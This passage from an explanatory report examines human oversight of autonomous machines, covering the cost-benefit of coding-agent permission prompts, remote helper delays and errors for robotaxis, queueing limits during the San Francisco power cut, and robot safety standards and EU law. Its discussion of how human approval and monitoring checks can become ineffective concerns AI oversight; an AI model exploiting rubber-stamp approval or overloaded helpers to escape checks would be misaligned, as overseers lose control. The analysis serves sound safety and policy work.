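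Software agents may have the same problem when they ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of such requests. This figure alone doesn't show that people are careless, because 93 per cent of the requests may well be harmless. The more useful figure would be the share k of harmful requests that users reject. If a request is harmful with probability p, the harm that remains after asking is e = (1 − k)p, so asking pays only if

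k × p > c/C

A user who approves everything has a k of zero, so each request takes time without preventing any harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause $500 of damage, and a programmer paid $60 an hour takes five seconds to read each request. The requests are then worth making only if the programmer catches at least one harmful request in six.

### Late answers and wrong answers

A helper who has been doing something else also needs time to understand the situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took back control of a simulated self-driving car when prompted, with no emergency. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. At a workbench, a person's hand can reach the robot arm in a fraction of a second, so a helper can't react fast enough to replace a shield that stops the arm.

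Remote helpers add a transmission delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports figures from driverless-car companies, whose average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds to helpers in the United States and 250 to those overseas. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay is a serious problem if someone is steering the car remotely. It matters much less if the car is stopped at a junction, waiting for an answer, because the person takes much longer than that to think, but the traffic may have changed by the time the answer arrives.

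The companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo relied on wrong information from a remote helper and illegally drove past a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can reject a wrong answer only if it can detect the error, and it requests help in situations that its own software can't resolve with confidence.

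Wrong answers also weaken the guarantees for robots that ask. KnowNo, the method that asks when several actions seem plausible, limits failures to some share δ of tasks on the assumption that the helper is always right. If the robot asks in a share q of tasks and the helper is wrong in a share e of those, the union bound gives a failure rate of at most

δ + q × e

In the kitchen experiment, δ was 15 per cent and q was 67 per cent. A helper who answered one in 20 questions wrongly would raise the limit to about 18.4 per cent. For a robot that must almost never fail, even a very good helper's error rate could be much larger than δ.

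### How a queue builds up

A helper who needs 30 seconds per answer can handle 120 queries an hour. At 115 queries an hour, some may still have to wait, because queries don't arrive at regular intervals. Several may come at once, and the helper can't use earlier idle time to answer them.

The standard model assumes that queries arrive at random and that answering times vary randomly around their average. If λ is the number of queries per hour and μ the number the helper can answer, the mean time from question to answer is

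1/(μ − λ) hours

| Queries per hour | Share of time the helper is busy | Mean time to an answer | One query in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |

These are long-run averages. If a helper starts the day with an empty queue, the average wait at 115 queries an hour takes many hours to reach 12 minutes. Waits are also shorter if every answer takes exactly 30 seconds, about 6 minutes instead of 12 in the last row. But the delay still rises steeply as λ approaches μ, and once λ exceeds μ the queue keeps growing. At 150 queries an hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, so a robot that sends a query at the end of the first hour waits about 15 minutes.

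A busy helper is also more likely to be tired. If fatigue lengthens the average answer from 30 to 35 seconds, the helper can handle only about 103 queries an hour. At 100 queries an hour, the mean time to an answer rises from 3 minutes to 21.

Robots get answers sooner when two helpers share a queue than when each helper has a separate one. With 200 queries an hour between the two helpers, the mean time to an answer is about 1.6 minutes instead of 3, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Sharing helps much less if the same event makes all the robots ask at once.

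### The power cut in San Francisco

One such event was the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo wrote soon afterwards that these checks had worked during smaller power cuts. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

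Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that not all these stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that some were due to congestion or other drivers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

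The delays affected people with no connection to Waymo. According to SFCTA, stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco quotes a city official as saying that her team called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one team member spent 53 minutes on hold.

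Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, the 70 helpers could handle about 8,400 requests an hour. If all 829 cars in one city had been on the road at once and each had sent a request every six minutes, they would have used nearly all of that capacity, leaving almost none for the other cities.

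Each question causes more delay as the queue grows, so the break-even rule suggests that a car should ask less readily. But a longer queue doesn't make it any safer to cross without confirmation. If both waiting and crossing are dangerous, the operator has to take cars off the road before the queue builds up. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can react sooner.

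Waymo has also put in place the system it had planned for telling its cars about power cuts. This seems a better remedy than hiring enough helpers for the worst day, because hundreds of cars were sending much the same query. But it works only for events the company has anticipated, and an earthquake could produce many different queries at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

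Outsiders can't work out how much human backup self-driving cars need. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often their remote operators step in.

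## What do safety standards and laws require of robots that learn?

Most safety rules for industrial robots concern the machine rather than the people who respond to its queries. In Europe, a manufacturer must show that a robot arm meets legal safety requirements before selling it, and usually does so by following international standards. Most of these standards assume that engineers can specify in advance what the safety controls will do, which is difficult if those controls learn from data.

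### From a risk assessment to a performance level

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. It applies to one safety function at a time, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close. The manufacturer considers how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine the performance level the function needs, from a to e.

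Suppose an arm could crush the hand of a worker who stands next to it all day. The function needs level d if she can usually pull her hand away in time, and level e if she hardly ever can. For someone who seldom comes near the arm, the corresponding levels are c and d. Thumm and colleagues say that applications in which robots and people work together commonly aim for level d.

| Level | PFHD | Average time between dangerous failures |
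|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The limit applies to each safety function separately, so a robot with five safety functions at level d could have almost five dangerous failures per million hours in total.

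### What certification requires besides a low PFHD

A manufacturer calculates the PFHD mainly from how often components such as sensors and relays fail. For most designs, under the standard, the manufacturer can claim an average of at most 100 years, or 876,000 hours, between dangerous failures of a single channel (a chain from sensor to brake). One channel without self-tests therefore has a PFHD of at least 1/876,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is slightly too high for level d. To reach level d, the manufacturer needs a channel that tests itself regularly or, more commonly, two channels, so that a single fault doesn't disable the protection.

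Suppose there are two such channels, and a daily test detects any fault. If they fail independently, both fail on the same day at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. But if 2 per cent of failures affect both channels, for example because a power surge destroys them, the rate is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 700 times as high. The standard therefore also requires measures against common causes, such as separate wiring or different technologies for the two channels.

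Because software doesn't wear out, ISO 13849-1 sets requirements for how engineers develop it rather than assigning it a failure rate. They must specify what the program should do, review and test it, and document every change. This process suits a braking routine, but nobody can specify the correct output of a hand detector for every possible image. A neural network can also detect a hand incorrectly even when every component works and the code contains no errors.

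The vision-based study by Thumm and colleagues counts such errors toward the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), a measure designed mainly for component failures. A second copy of the same network would help if a processor failed, but it would misjudge a hand whenever the first copy did.

### Sharing a workspace under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the robot's tool and surroundings. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, incorporates the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. It treats "collaborative" as a property of the application, since a harmless arm can become dangerous when its tool is changed, for example from a sponge to a knife.

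A manufacturer can protect people in a shared workspace by *speed and separation monitoring*, which means the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the robot's stopping time and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a body part can reach before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second.

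An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds travels 25 centimetres before it stops. The person can cover 64 centimetres in that time. Adding 15 centimetres for C and Z together gives a minimum distance of 1.04 metres.

SARA shield applies the same worst-case reasoning to each body part, but ordinary installations are much cruder. Thumm and colleagues describe systems that stop the robot if anything enters a fixed zone. These systems treat every object in the zone as a person and represent that person as a cylinder based on arm span. A designer who replaces the worst-case speed with learned predictions has to justify them without the standard's formula.

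With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people as long as the contact stays below the limits for the body part. ISO/TS 15066 allows a sustained force of 140 newtons on the hand and 65 newtons on the face. It allows twice as much on the hand for a brief impact, but makes no such allowance for the face. The manufacturer can check the forces with an instrument that imitates the stiffness of the body part.

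Both methods limit what the arm can do regardless of how the policy chooses its actions. A manufacturer can therefore use them with a learned policy, as long as the policy can't override the certified controls.

### Robots that fall when the power fails

A two-legged robot may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts its power, so it needs rules that define a different safe state. An international working group is writing them in ISO 25785-1. In a talk reported by ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade association, said the working group couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their numbers of arms, legs and wheels. The standard will instead cover industrial mobile robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, including four-legged ones.

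The project officially began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. It is scheduled to take 36 months, with publication around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers can apply parts of the existing standards, but have to work out for themselves how such a robot should stop safely.

China will have national standards for humanoids sooner. Six of them come into force on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with E Lei, who leads standards work at the organisation that drafted the part on motion control. Five contain technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulation platform on which different companies can test their robots under the same conditions. The article gives these figures:

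| Ability | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |
| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, without a load | At least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | At least 200 per second |
| Success in grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success in grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% |

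The newspaper calls 0.5 metres per second both a recommended maximum and a safety "red line". These differ, because a robot can usually exceed a recommended maximum and still conform to a standard. The robot must also be able to walk at least twice as fast away from people, so the limit helps only if the robot detects that a person is near.

Walking slowly makes a collision less severe but not harmless. At 0.5 metres per second, the 60-kilogram robot described earlier has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. A fall releases about 70 times as much, and the robot can fall even while standing still.

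The success rates measure task performance rather than safety. A robot with a true success rate below 90 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 29 grasps in a row, so a manufacturer can test this requirement in an afternoon. Testing for a PFHD of 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million hours. E Lei describes the figures as a minimum that manufacturers and users agreed on, and expects related standards to follow.

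In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, some of them on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address standards, which lag behind the technology.

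### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are generally voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give the original date of 14 January, which the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can usually assess it without an outside body, then declare that it conforms and attach the CE mark. Six categories need a third-party assessment, listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Two of them concern learning machines:

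- safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving"
- machines with such a system built in, if the system hasn't been on the market separately

In the second case, the assessor examines only the built-in system. If a learned policy chooses an arm's movements and a conventional shield stops the arm in time, the safety function doesn't use machine learning, so the arm probably falls outside both categories. A neural network that locates the worker's hands for the shield is much more likely to need an outside assessment.

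Whether it does may depend on what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define the term. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that it can include a network whose parameters are fixed after training, if training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, however, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and a fixed network might have only machine learning. Intertek's reading would protect workers better, because a network can fail to detect a hand whether or not it is still learning. But this reading makes the words "self-evolving" almost redundant.

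The regulation also requires the manufacturer of such a machine to include in its risk assessment hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. A shield can help enforce the movement space however the policy changes. Without one, the manufacturer would have to predict what every later version of the policy might do.

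### What changed in 2026

The European Union's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, was also going to apply to high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap in July 2026. The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

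The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for other high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve product sectors, but that only machinery left the AI Act's framework.

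The European Trade Union Confederation criticises the result in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. It gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record of why. It warns that workers will lack safeguards designed for AI until 2028, and that the new version of those safeguards could be weaker.

The second concern is stronger. AI in other regulated products also has until August 2028 to comply, so the wait comes from the general postponement. Moving machinery out of the AI Act adds to it only if the Commission is late. The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, although these records are for the authorities and needn't be available to workers. But nobody knows yet how well the new requirements will match the old ones. EUROGIP's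 *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise concludes that the effectiveness of the new requirements will depend on their exact text.

The omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The forklift's emergency brake meets both criteria. A policy that only makes an arm faster could meet the second, unless a separate shield ensures that its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

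### Statistical evidence or worst-case design

The standards and laws use parts of the theorists' approach, but none requires a proven limit on the risk from the robot as a whole.

| Rule | Evidence about the machine | Treatment of people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Failure rates, architecture and development process | Broad classes of exposure and ability to escape |
| ISO 10218, separation | Stopping time and distance | Worst-case or measured speed |
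| ISO 10218, force limits | Force and pressure of contacts | Limits for each body part |
| Chinese humanoid standards | Success rates and response times | Recommended robot speed nearby |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, with outside checks for some learned safety functions | Intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| AI Act | Tests against thresholds chosen in advance | Ability to oversee and stop the system |

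ISO 13849-1 accepts probabilities for component failures, while ISO 10218 generally relies on worst-case assumptions about how people move. A method such as SARA shield fits both standards well because its proof covers human movement and the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) covers the hardware. Conformal prediction fits less well because it uses statistics about how people move instead of worst-case assumptions.

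The AI Act is more open to statistical evidence. It requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, but sets no numbers. The Commission must carry this requirement, among others, over to machinery, which could give learned safety functions a clearer legal route. However, a threshold of 95 per cent would be meaningless without a statement of what may happen in the other 5 per cent of cases.

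The rules for driverless vehicles are already more detailed. The European Union sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's traffic scenarios and validation results, including simulations, and specifies which data the manufacturer must report once the vehicles are in use. A similar reporting duty for robot arms would help detect changes in workers' behaviour that tests before sale could not reveal.

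### What the rules require of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For machinery, this oversight duty will apply only through the Commission's new requirements.

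Article 26 of the act also requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This article is not on the list of provisions the Commission must carry over. A factory could therefore have a robot designed to be overseen but no equivalent AI-specific rule about who oversees it, although employers would still have other duties to train and protect their staff.

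The Machinery Regulation comes closest to limiting the burden on helpers. It requires manufacturers to eliminate an operator's fatigue and psychological stress or reduce them as far as possible, and to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. For autonomous mobile machines, it also describes a supervisor who can stop or restart the machine remotely. The machine must alert this supervisor to dangerous situations.

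None of these rules sets a maximum query rate, a maximum wait for an answer or a minimum number of helpers per robot. A manufacturer could plan for one person to answer 115 queries an hour, with an average wait of 12 minutes, without violating any numerical limit in the rules. An inspector could still object that the job is too tiring, but could not cite a numerical limit in support.

ISO 13849-1 assigns performance levels only to control systems, so they can't be used to rate a human helper. A helper who gives one wrong answer in 200 has no probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), and the manufacturer can't use the helper's judgement to raise a collision check from level c to level d. This protects workers from a design that depends on a helper's constant attention. But for decisions that a collision check doesn't cover, such as which bowl to put in a microwave, no performance level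 shows whether the helper is reliable enough.
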